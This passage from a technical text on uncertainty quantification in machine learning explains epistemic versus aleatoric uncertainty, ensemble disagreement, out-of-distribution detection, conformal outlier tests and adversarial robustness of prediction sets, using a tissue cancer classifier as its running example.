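Suppose M models, such as the members of an ensemble or samples from a posterior, give the predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for one input, and $\bar p$ is their average. The entropy of the average then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

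This holds because $\text{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)$ equals $-H(p_m) - \sum_y p_m(y)\log \bar p(y)$, and averaging the last term over the models gives $H(\bar p)$. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label from learning which model is right.

The table compares two pairs of models that label an image as benign or cancer.

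| Predictions of the two models | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

Both pairs have the same average prediction, so a user who sees only the average can't tell them apart. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares this to consulting several doctors, who may all be too unsure to diagnose or may contradict each other. If both models give benign and cancer equal probability, more training images of the same kind will probably not help, and a pathologist might order another stain. If one model gives benign 0.9 and the other gives cancer 0.9, at least one of them is badly wrong about this kind of tissue, and labelling more examples of it should show which.

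In the earlier example of three cancer patients, models A and B gave cancer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The epistemic part of the uncertainty fell from 0.19 nats to 0.01 because the data from the three patients nearly ruled out model B.

### When more data does not help

That example fits the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal gave an influential version of this definition in 2017. However, Young (2026) proved in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the definition and the entropy measure can contradict each other.

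The proof uses inputs from two regions. All the training data come from region 0, where every label is a fair coin flip. In region 1, every label equals a hidden bit J, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and has no effect on the labels in region 0. The task is to predict a label in region 1.

A million training labels contain no information about J, so the best prediction is an even split, with one bit of total uncertainty. None of this uncertainty is aleatoric, because anyone who knew J could predict the label with certainty. The entropy measure therefore classifies the whole bit as epistemic, regardless of the amount of training data. Under the usual definition, none of it is epistemic because more training data never reduces it, even though a single label from region 1 would reveal J and remove all the uncertainty.

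The bladder example could work the same way. If some growth pattern is harmless in the prostate, a million more prostate biopsies may not show whether it is cancerous in the bladder, but a few labelled bladder biopsies might.

The theorem has three premises:

1. Before any data arrive, both values of the hidden fact are possible.
2. All further training data come from the same source as before.
3. Data from that source have exactly the same distribution whichever value is true.

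Real data rarely satisfy the third premise exactly. If even a small share of the training data comes from region 1, the uncertainty falls to zero as the training set grows. But if that share is one in 1,000, a training set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none from region 1.

Young also covers noisy labels. If labels in region 1 match J only 90% of the time, the epistemic part is 0.37 nats, the same as for the two models that contradict each other. Ten labels from region 1 reduce it to below 0.01 nats on average, while labels from region 0 still have no effect.

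One could reply that "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily by more data from the same source. Young accepts this but points out that it changes the definition, because one must then say which data a user may collect. Uncertainty then has three parts: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more data from the same source can remove, and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can remove. The theorem is therefore partly about wording, but the wording matters in practice. Some active learning systems, which choose examples for people to label, respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source, and in the two-region example they would waste their whole labeling budget.

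Data can even increase the epistemic part. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of being ill, and a test kit has a 50% chance of reversing every result. Before the test, knowing whether the kit is reversed would not help predict whether the patient is ill, so all one bit of uncertainty about the illness is aleatoric. After a positive result, the patient is ill if and only if the kit is not reversed, so all one bit is epistemic. This is a medical version of an abstract example in Young's paper.

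### What ensemble disagreement measures

In practice, users compute the epistemic part of uncertainty from how much the members of an ensemble disagree. Young proved that in two kinds of training, this disagreement depends on the training procedure and not on the true epistemic uncertainty.

Ensemble disagreement can underestimate epistemic uncertainty when the networks are trained on many simulated tasks to make predictions from a small data set given as input. Suppose each task is a noisy two-region problem with its own J. J is 1 in half the tasks and the input contains no information about it, so an even split gives the lowest average loss. If the best predictor is unique, the network can represent it, and training reaches it from any starting point, all ensemble members learn the same even split. Their disagreement falls to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.37 nats.

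Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks. Disagreement among the members fell from 0.23 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. In a correct sample from the posterior, half the members would predict 0.9 and the other half 0.1. Checking calibration would not reveal the problem, because a prediction of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated across the tasks.

The other result concerns linear models with more weights than training examples, noiseless data and no weight decay. If one input was always zero in training, like the dead pixels described earlier, gradient descent leaves that input's weight at its random starting value. If the starting values have a standard deviation of α, the ensemble members' predictions for a new case where that input is 3 have a variance of 9α². The Bayesian variance is 9τ², where τ is the standard deviation of the prior. With α = 0.1 and τ =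 1, the ensemble's variance is 0.09 instead of 9.

Developers usually choose α to make training work well, not to express a belief about the weights. Weight decay would remove this disagreement by pulling the unused weight to zero.

An ordinary deep ensemble trained on one data set is closer to the linear case, but it is nonlinear and its training stops early, so neither theorem covers it directly. The results are consistent with the good calibration that Ovadia and colleagues measured for ensembles on corrupted images, but they show that a user needs further justification before treating disagreement among members as a measure of missing knowledge. One option, which Young credits to Ian Osband and colleagues, is to draw each member's starting weights from the prior and keep training anchored to them.

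### Disagreement in large models

Averages of several networks disagree less than single networks do. If the predictions of single networks have a variance of v, the averages of M networks have a variance of v/M. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, demonstrated this by dividing the same 24 networks, trained on CIFAR-10, into groups of different sizes and comparing the groups' average predictions. As the groups grew from one network to 12, the disagreement between them on unfamiliar images fell sharply because more of the networks' disagreement was inside the groups.

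Kirsch suspects that a wide network behaves like an average of many smaller ones. On handwritten digits, the members of ten-network ensembles disagreed less as the networks became wider, although accuracy barely changed. Kirsch then extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by masking different weights, and they disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained wide networks. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis because Kirsch optimised the masks to make the extracted networks differ.

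Less disagreement is a problem only if it falls faster than the true uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared the two by splitting the average model's avoidable loss, which is its loss above the lowest achievable level:

$$\text{avoidable loss of the average model} = \text{disagreement} + \text{avoidable loss of the ensemble}$$

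Disagreement here is the amount by which combining the models lowers the loss. The ensemble's avoidable loss also includes mistakes that all its members share, which cannot be detected by comparing them.

Disagreement and the ensemble's avoidable loss both shrink as models grow. For pairs of similarly sized Qwen models, the fitted curves imply that making the models ten times larger reduces disagreement by about 24% and the ensemble's avoidable loss by about 47%. Disagreement therefore makes up a growing share of their total. This share is uncertain because nobody knows the lowest achievable loss exactly.

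The same team found that ensemble members disagree much less when they share part of their training to save compute. They estimate that members sharing the first half of their training disagree about 63% less than members trained separately. Members that shared about 60% of their training and then trained only small added components disagreed one-quarter to one-half as much as members that shared the same amount but kept training all their weights. These experiments used only language models, but a hospital that fine-tunes five copies of one pretrained image classifier may have the same problem.

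### Uncertain weights, certain predictions

A network can also have uncertain weights when its predictions are certain. Suppose the true function is ReLU(x), which a single hidden unit can represent with an input weight and an output weight of 1. A network with two hidden units can represent it in many ways, for example

$$0.6\,\text{ReLU}(0.6x) + 0.8\,\text{ReLU}(0.8x) = (0.36+0.64)\,\text{ReLU}(x)$$

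Any other pair of non-negative numbers whose squares sum to 1 would work as well as 0.6 and 0.8. The squared weights always sum to 2, so a normal prior with equal variances does not favour any of these solutions either. Even with unlimited data, the posterior over the weights remains spread out, while the variance of the predictions falls to zero.

*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) analyses ReLU networks with one hidden layer and counts the remaining uncertainty about their weights as epistemic, even though more data cannot remove it. Young counts only uncertainty about the predictions, which seems the better choice for anyone using a tissue classifier. A researcher trying to interpret individual weights would need Rügamer's definition.

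### Conflict, ignorance and decisions

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) argues that mutual information measures disagreement between models, not ignorance. Let θ be the probability that tissue with a certain pattern is cancerous. The table gives the decomposition, in bits, for two beliefs about θ.

| Belief about θ | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
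| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Either 0 or 1, with equal probability | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The belief that only 0 and 1 are possible values scores higher on epistemic uncertainty than the uniform belief. Wimmer and colleagues expect the uniform belief to score highest, because people often use it to represent complete ignorance.

They also question whether epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before any data arrive, a good measure would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum. If both use the same scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even if the outcome is random.

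The 0.28 bits do, however, measure how much learning θ would reduce uncertainty about the next patient on average. Someone with the uniform belief starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and would still have an average of 0.72 bits after learning θ. Kirsch similarly defends mutual information as a measure of how much further data could reduce uncertainty about predictions. The criticism is valid against calling the number "ignorance", but not against using it to estimate the value of learning θ.

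Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, add that this estimate can be very inaccurate in a particular case. If θ is actually 0.99, enough data would remove 0.92 bits of uncertainty, and if θ is 0.5, data would remove none. The 0.28 bits is an average over the values of θ that the user considers possible.

The aleatoric part is also an estimate, and it depends on what the model has learned so far. When Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on larger and larger samples of the same data, the aleatoric estimate fell in three of four experiments, although the noise in the data had not changed.

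Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision the user has to make and defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. This gives entropy when the action is to state probabilities and the loss is logarithmic, and variance when the action is to predict a number and the loss is squared error.

The measure of uncertainty depends on the decision. Suppose a missed cancer has a loss of 10 and an unnecessary repeat biopsy has a loss of 1. At a cancer probability of 0.5, repeating the biopsy is best and has an expected loss of 0.5. At a probability of 0.05, not repeating it is best and has the same expected loss. The two cases are therefore equally uncertain for this decision, although their entropies are 0.69 and 0.20 nats.

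How much of this uncertainty is reducible also depends on how the model learns and how the user will collect data, which agrees with the reply to Young's theorem. It depends, too, on what the user can observe, as with the second stain that might resolve a borderline image. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which people usually treat as random but could partly predict if they knew the coin's physical state.

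Mutual information can still be useful for choosing data. In active learning experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues report, choosing examples by mutual information led to better models than choosing them by total entropy, even though total entropy was the better estimate of how far uncertainty would eventually fall. They suggest that mutual information works because it roughly measures how much the next label would reveal about the model's parameters.

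### Separating the two parts in practice

Aleatoric and epistemic estimates are often so strongly correlated that they provide little separate information. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) applied the entropy decomposition to 12 methods on ImageNet, including deep ensembles, dropout and SNGP. The rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for every method.

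Some correlation between epistemic and aleatoric estimates is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. When they took the epistemic estimate from a method based on distance to the training data and the aleatoric estimate from an ordinary network, the correlation fell to 0.15. But they had tuned the distance method on the same kind of corrupted images they used to test it, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was more severe.

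Estimating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with different methods does not always separate them. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) describes a system that takes this approach, yet the two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.91 in one of its Bayesian models.

Two papers report better results from training the epistemic and aleatoric estimates for separate purposes. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one set of parameters to predict the model's errors and another to predict ambiguity in the labels. This greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks without making predictions worse. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the epistemic estimate was higher for wrong predictions than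 for correct ones, while the aleatoric estimate was nearly the same for both. The aleatoric estimate followed disagreement between human annotators, but only on data sets that recorded it. Most tissue collections have one label per image, which would make this approach hard to use.

A low correlation does not prove that either estimate is right, since a random number would also be uncorrelated with the aleatoric part. A more practical test is whether treating the two parts separately improves predictions. Heiss and colleagues did this by calibrating an ensemble with two constants. If $f_m$ is the list of scores from member m and $\bar f$ is the average over members, their method replaces $f_m$ with

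$$\frac{\bar f + c_2\,(f_m - \bar f)}{c_1}$$

before applying softmax and averaging. The constant $c_1$ works like an ordinary temperature, and $c_2$ increases or decreases the disagreement.

Suppose two members give cancer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 for one image, and both give 0.7 for another. Both averages are 0.7, so ordinary temperature scaling of the average treats the images identically. With $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 2$, the probability falls to 0.61 for the image on which the members disagree and stays at 0.7 for the other.

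Heiss and colleagues chose the constants by minimising the logarithmic loss on held-out data. On text classification tasks, the resulting loss was up to 15% lower than with other calibration methods, and an ensemble of five sometimes outperformed a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50. Disagreement can produce these gains without equalling the true epistemic uncertainty, as long as it contains information about errors that the average prediction lacks.

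## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An alarm for unfamiliar inputs tests whether an input came from the same source as a reference collection, usually the training or calibration data. It does not test whether the classifier's label is right: the lung model mentioned earlier correctly labelled squamous cancers from organs absent from its training data, and every classifier mislabels some familiar images. The usual measure of an alarm's quality is the AUROC, the probability that it gives a random unfamiliar input a higher score than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

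Researchers have no agreed definition of an out-of-distribution input. D'Angelo and Henning use the term for inputs that are improbable or impossible under the distribution of the training inputs, but they do not offer this as a general definition. They argue that nobody can prove a detector works without first defining what it should detect.

Whether an input counts as improbable depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose the stain intensity of familiar images varies evenly between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1 throughout that range and no value is unusual. If the laboratory stores the square of the intensity instead, the density is 5 at a stored value of 0.01 and 0.5 at a stored value of 1. A detector that flags low densities would now flag the most intensely stained images first, even though the images have not changed.

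### Why a conformal set is not an alarm

The bladder image from the first section had a softmax output of 0.97 for cancer. The earlier conformal threshold includes every label with a probability of at least 0.28, so the prediction set is {cancer}. The clearest prostate images also get sets of one label, so the bladder image can't be distinguished from them by set size.

No image can get an empty set with this threshold, though an empty set might seem a better warning. The three probabilities sum to 1, so at least one is 1/3 or more, which is enough for its label to be included even if the image is random noise. The stricter threshold in the same example, which admitted only labels with a probability of at least 0.60, gives an empty set to the borderline prostate image, whose output is (0.04, 0.49, 0.47). The bladder image still gets {cancer}.

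A prediction set also cannot contain a label that is missing from the list of known labels. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* that new labels can appear even when the data are exchangeable. If the next label is new with probability ν, the guaranteed coverage falls from 1 − α to 1 − α − ν. For example, if 5% of a laboratory's cases have a diagnosis that is absent from its labelled data, its 90% prediction sets are guaranteed only 85% coverage.

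The method adds a "joker", which stands for any label not yet seen, to the prediction set unless a test rules out a new label. The simplest version of the test uses only the labels. Suppose a laboratory has 999 labelled images, and 19 diagnoses occur exactly once among them. The p-value for "the next label is new" is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.02. The next label is new exactly when it occurs once among the 1,000 images, and by exchangeability the next image is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. A small p-value therefore means new labels are rare, and the method can omit the joker. A more powerful version also uses the image's appearance. Both versions assume that new diagnoses come from the same source as the old ones, which is not true of a bladder slide sent to the wrong laboratory.

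Some conformal methods produce empty prediction sets, which can signal that an input is unfamiliar. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) describes BCOPS, which measures how well an image conforms to each class. These measurements need not sum to 1, so an image can fit none of the classes. However, with 95% coverage, up to 5% of familiar images may also get empty sets.

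### Conformal outlier tests

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, address the question directly with a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration inputs. The user needs a score for strangeness, such as the distance from an image's features to those of the nearest training image. The calibration images must be familiar ones that played no part in building the score, but they need no diagnoses. If larger scores mean stranger images, the p-value is

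$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}$$

If only one of 99 calibration images scores at least as high as the new image, the new image's p-value is (1 + 1)/100 = 0.02. A familiar image is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 2% chance of getting a p-value of 0.02 or less. A laboratory that flags images with p-values of 0.05 or less will wrongly flag at most 5% of familiar images on average.

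The test does not limit how many outliers the laboratory misses. If the score is a random number, the test flags 5% of familiar images and 5% of bladder images. If the network maps bladder tissue to the features of a prostate cancer in the training set, the distance is close to zero and the p-value close to 1.

The limit on false alarms is also an average over calibration sets. With 100 calibration images and a threshold of 0.1, about 5.5% of laboratories will have a long-run false alarm rate above 15%. Bates and colleagues derive adjusted p-values that are valid for at least 90% of calibration sets, or any other share the user chooses. With 1,000 calibration images, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046.

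### Many inputs at once

Most alarms can be false even when the false alarm rate per image is low. Suppose 1,000 images include five outliers. A threshold of 0.05 flags about 50 familiar images, so even if the test finds all five outliers, about 91% of its alarms are false.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of familiar inputs among those flagged. To keep it below α for a batch of m inputs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m. It then flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values.

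Conformal p-values are not independent, because they all use the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain few strange images, every new image looks stranger. This can invalidate standard procedures such as Fisher's test, which pools p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues calculated that the test's false alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5% when both sets are large and there are three times as many test images as calibration images. They proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid because the dependence is positive, although this guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

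The procedure needs a lot of calibration data when outliers are rare. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so it can flag k inputs only if

$$\frac{1}{n+1} \le \frac{\alpha k}{m}$$

Flagging a single outlier among 1,000 inputs at a false discovery rate of 10% requires at least 9,999 calibration images, because 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration images, must be at most 0.0001.

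| Outliers among 1,000 inputs | Calibration images needed to flag them alone |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 9,999 |
| 2 | 4,999 |
| 5 | 1,999 |
| 10 | 999 |
| 50 | 199 |

*Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) considers a case with 1,000 calibration images and 1,000 test inputs. If the score ranks every outlier above every familiar image, the procedure finds all the outliers when there are ten, but when there are five it finds them only 3.1% of the time. To flag anything, it must flag at least ten inputs, so with five outliers, five familiar test images must also score higher than all the calibration images. Each of the five highest-scoring familiar images is about equally likely to be a test image or a calibration image, so the chance that all five are test images is about 1/32.

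Smaller batches do not solve the problem. A batch of 10 needs only 99 calibration images, but each batch without outliers has up to a 10% chance of a false alarm. Over 100 batches, a laboratory could get about ten false alarms for its one outlier.

Randomisation is another possible shortcut. When an image scores higher than all 99 calibration images, one can replace its p-value of 0.01 with a random number between 0 and 0.01. The new p-value is still valid, but it has only a 1% chance of falling below the required 0.0001. In *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, Deng and Fu (2026) conclude that randomisation can add discoveries but does not generally replace calibration data. They also show that giving the smallest random numbers to the highest-scoring images can make the p-values invalid.

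AUROC is a poor measure of performance here, because the procedure depends on how many outliers score higher than nearly all familiar inputs. Suppose one detector ranks half the outliers above every familiar input and scores the other half like familiar ones. A second spreads all the outliers evenly over the top half of the familiar scores. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the first finds about 50% of the outliers and the second 0.2%. Hennhöfer and Preisach found in simulations that detectors with equal AUROC can differ by tens of percentage points in the share of outliers they find.

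### The Bayesian argument

Conformal tests need a score for how strange an input is, and a popular candidate is the disagreement among plausible models in a Bayesian posterior. The argument is that these models must all fit the training data, so they agree near it but may disagree far from it. High epistemic uncertainty, measured by variance or mutual information, should then indicate an unfamiliar input. A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel does become more uncertain far from its training data.

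D'Angelo and Henning give a counterexample. Suppose only two hypotheses are possible, and their predictions differ at every input. Data from a small region can show which one is true, and the uncertainty then disappears everywhere.

For example, the earlier models A and B gave cancer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for a prostate pattern. Suppose they give 0.9 and 0.1 for a piece of bladder tissue. Before any data, the epistemic uncertainty about the bladder tissue is 0.37 nats. After three prostate patients with the pattern all turn out to have cancer, model A has a posterior probability of 0.985. The uncertainty about the bladder tissue falls to 0.03 nats, even though the data include no bladder tissue.

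This inference is correct if A and B are the only possibilities. The low uncertainty means that the model assigns a high probability to one answer, which it can do without having been trained on similar tissue. Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, but D'Angelo and Henning argue that this flexibility alone does not guarantee that the functions that fit the training data will disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Whether they disagree depends on the prior over functions, which comes from the architecture and the prior over weights.

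Their experiments support this. On two-dimensional data, the uncertainty of a Gaussian process with a ReLU network's kernel did not follow the location of the training points, and the sampled networks described earlier behaved similarly. In a one-dimensional problem, two priors on the same network's weights both gave a good fit but very different uncertainty away from the data. Approximation error cannot explain the Gaussian process results, because those calculations were exact.

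They also trained exact Gaussian processes to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, again with a ReLU kernel, and tested them on pictures of clothing. Uncertainty was much higher for the most uncertain digit in the test set than for the least uncertain piece of clothing. The uncertainties of the two groups therefore overlap, but this comparison of extremes doesn't show by how much. Henning and colleagues acknowledge that computational demands limited the experiments in their earlier version to low-dimensional problems.

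A prior that improves predictions can also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. The periodic kernel described earlier lets the model extrapolate, but for the same reason its uncertainty stays low far from the training data. D'Angelo and Henning therefore suggest testing a detector by generating inputs for which the model has low uncertainty and checking whether they resemble the training data, rather than collecting unfamiliar inputs, which are endlessly varied.

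### What a classifier has no reason to learn

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader objection that applies to any detector built on an ordinary classifier. Some of these detectors measure how far an input's features are from the training features, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from a different distribution than the training data.

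Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. They tried to detect the dogs using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, relative to how much the features normally vary in each direction. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The network represented dogs and cats with almost the same features, because telling cats from trucks does not require the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

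One test of how much of the problem lies in the features was to train a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Real detectors don't have access to examples of the unfamiliar images, yet even this classifier made errors on difficult image collections. When the features do contain the necessary information, a detector still has to find it. Keeping only the most useful directions in the features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one collection made detection worse on others.

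Detectors that use the classifier's confidence have different problems. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give, and the AUROC for separating these photographs from unfamiliar ones was only about 0.6. On pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, every method was close to chance. Across 14 models, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

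One of their language results is less convincing. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another classified over 95% of examples from a second dataset, SNLI, as familiar. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so a model that handles it well has no obvious need to flag its examples as unfamiliar.

### Proposed remedies and replies

Li and colleagues also argue that better estimates of epistemic uncertainty would not help detect unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited familiar data, the posterior settles on one model and epistemic uncertainty vanishes, but the model can still receive unfamiliar inputs. They tested this with a network that was Bayesian only in its last layer. As the training set grew, the network got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and its performance approached that of a network with a single setting of its weights.

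That argument does not hold for every Bayesian model. Familiar images can determine every weight in a small last layer, much as data settled the question between A and B, but they never determine the weights attached to dead pixels. A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel also keeps its full variance far from the data, however many examples it is trained on. In these models, some epistemic uncertainty remains even with unlimited data. But if dogs and cats have the same features, a Gaussian process on those features cannot tell them apart either.

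Larger models trained on more data detect unfamiliar images better, but progress on difficult cases is slow. For a large vision transformer trained on images from the internet, the linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC, and the best practical detector did worse.

Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unrelated images. It improved detection on most tests with new classes, but it reduced accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects that looked different from the training images, because the network had learned to assign low confidence to too many images.

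A detector can also model the inputs themselves and flag those with low density, but an accurate model of the familiar inputs does not always give the best detector. Li and colleagues give an example where familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct model flags large values of |x|, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model with its mean far to the left flags large values of x and reaches 0.92. But if the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.08, while the correct model's would still be 0.86. The best detector therefore depends on which unfamiliar inputs arrive, and the accurate model is the safer choice when that is unknown.

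Two recent results favour detectors based on uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) compared uncertainty measures derived from different loss functions and found that mutual information was best at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) reports a similar success on laser scans of street scenes. Its measure of epistemic uncertainty outperformed existing methods, including a deep ensemble that completely missed a placard, but it also assigned high uncertainty to some familiar fences, poles and cyclists.

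These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' criticism. The best available measure can still fail on dogs that share the features of cats. Images very different from the training data are easier to detect, but even their uncertainty scores overlap with those of familiar images. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, shows that a dropout network trained on digits gave very low uncertainty to some clothing images and high uncertainty to some real digits.

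The most direct way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to add a class for "anything else" and train the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network recognised bottles and cans as "anything else" but not hamsters or mice, which are more closely related to the original classes. They consider it unrealistic to collect representative examples for self-driving cars, which keep encountering new things. This is easier for a pathology laboratory, which knows which organs it receives and can include bladder tissue in the extra class.

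No detector can distinguish a new class from an old one that looks exactly the same. Ngnie proved in *CP-POL + PPI* that no detector can reliably identify unseen classes from inputs alone without structural assumptions. The proof uses the statistician Lucien Le Cam's method of comparing two possible worlds. Suppose a growth pattern is an ordinary benign change in one world and a disease missing from the training labels in the other, but the images are identical. A detector that sees only images must flag the pattern equally often in both worlds. If it flags 5% of these images, it has a false alarm rate of 5% in the first world and misses 95% of the new disease in the second. Any useful guarantee therefore has to assume that new classes differ from old ones in a way the score can measure.

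### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An adversary may choose an input because of how the model responds to it. The best-known cases are adversarial examples, images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong label.

Such choices break exchangeability, so the new image's score is no longer equally likely to take any rank. If someone selects an image because its true label has a very high nonconformity score, that score ranks at the top every time, and the prediction set misses the label. Coverage on these images can be zero without contradicting the theorem. Adaptive conformal inference keeps its long-run miss rate because its bound holds for any sequence. However, it requires the true labels afterwards, and the adversary can influence which cases it misses.

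Asaf Gendler and colleagues found in 2022 that adversarial changes to the inputs push the coverage of ordinary conformal sets well below its target on standard image datasets. Bayesian averaging does not reliably protect against such changes either. Ginevra Carbone and colleagues argued in 2020 that it protects very wide networks with unlimited data against a common type of adversarial change. But Yunzhen Feng and colleagues reported in 2024 that practical Bayesian networks, including ones sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, were highly vulnerable. They also found that small changes made Bayesian uncertainty fail to detect altered images or new classes.

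Certified conformal methods restore coverage for changes up to a chosen size. If no such change can raise the true label's score by more than c, adding c to the threshold is enough, because a true label that was in the set before the change will still be in it afterwards. With c = 0.1, the tissue classifier's threshold would rise from 0.72 to 0.82, so it would admit labels with a probability of at least 0.18 instead of 0.28. An image with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 would then get two labels instead of one. With c = 0.28, every set would contain all three labels.

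An ordinary network has no useful limit on c, so Gendler and colleagues average the score over many copies of the image with random noise added. A small change to the image can move this average only slightly. Let r be the size of the largest change allowed and σ the standard deviation of the noise. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, a threshold q on the averaged scores becomes

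$$q' = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

For q = 0.72, this gives 0.86 when r is half of σ, 0.94 when they are equal, and 0.995 when r is twice σ. More noise therefore allows a lower threshold, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

In practice, one can average over only a limited number of noisy copies, and the original guarantee did not account for the resulting error. Ge Yan, Yaniv Romano and Tsui-Wei Weng corrected this in 2024 and found that the method's prediction sets then included every label on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their improved versions made the sets up to 4.4, 5.5 and 17 times smaller on the three datasets, respectively. On ImageNet, a set 17 times smaller still contains about 60 of the 1,000 labels.

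## Combining Bayesian models with conformal prediction

A 90% interval means one thing in Bayesian statistics and another in conformal prediction. Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, write both guarantees as formulas. The conformal guarantee is

$$\mathbb{P}_P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every distribution } P$$

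where the probability includes the random draw of the n earlier examples as well as the new one. The Bayesian guarantee is

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(x_{n+1}) \mid x_{n+1}, D\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where D is the observed data and the probability comes from the model's posterior predictive distribution. The Bayesian statement is about this patient and this data set, but it is only as good as the model and the prior. The conformal statement needs neither, but it is only an average.

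Suppose a laboratory uses a Bayesian model to predict tumour diameters, and the model assigns nearly all its posterior probability to normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 mm. Its 90% interval is the prediction plus or minus 3.3 mm. The laboratory also computes a conformal interval from the absolute errors of the same predictions. The table shows the actual coverage of both intervals.

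| Case | Bayesian interval | Conformal interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model and prior are right | 90% for every patient | 90% on average |
| The model is wrong and the standard deviation is really 4 mm | 59% | 90% on average |
| The model is right, but there are only 19 calibration images | 90% | 90% on average, but under 80% for about 8% of calibration sets |
| The standard deviation rises from 2 to 4 mm after calibration | 59% | 59%, with a large calibration set |

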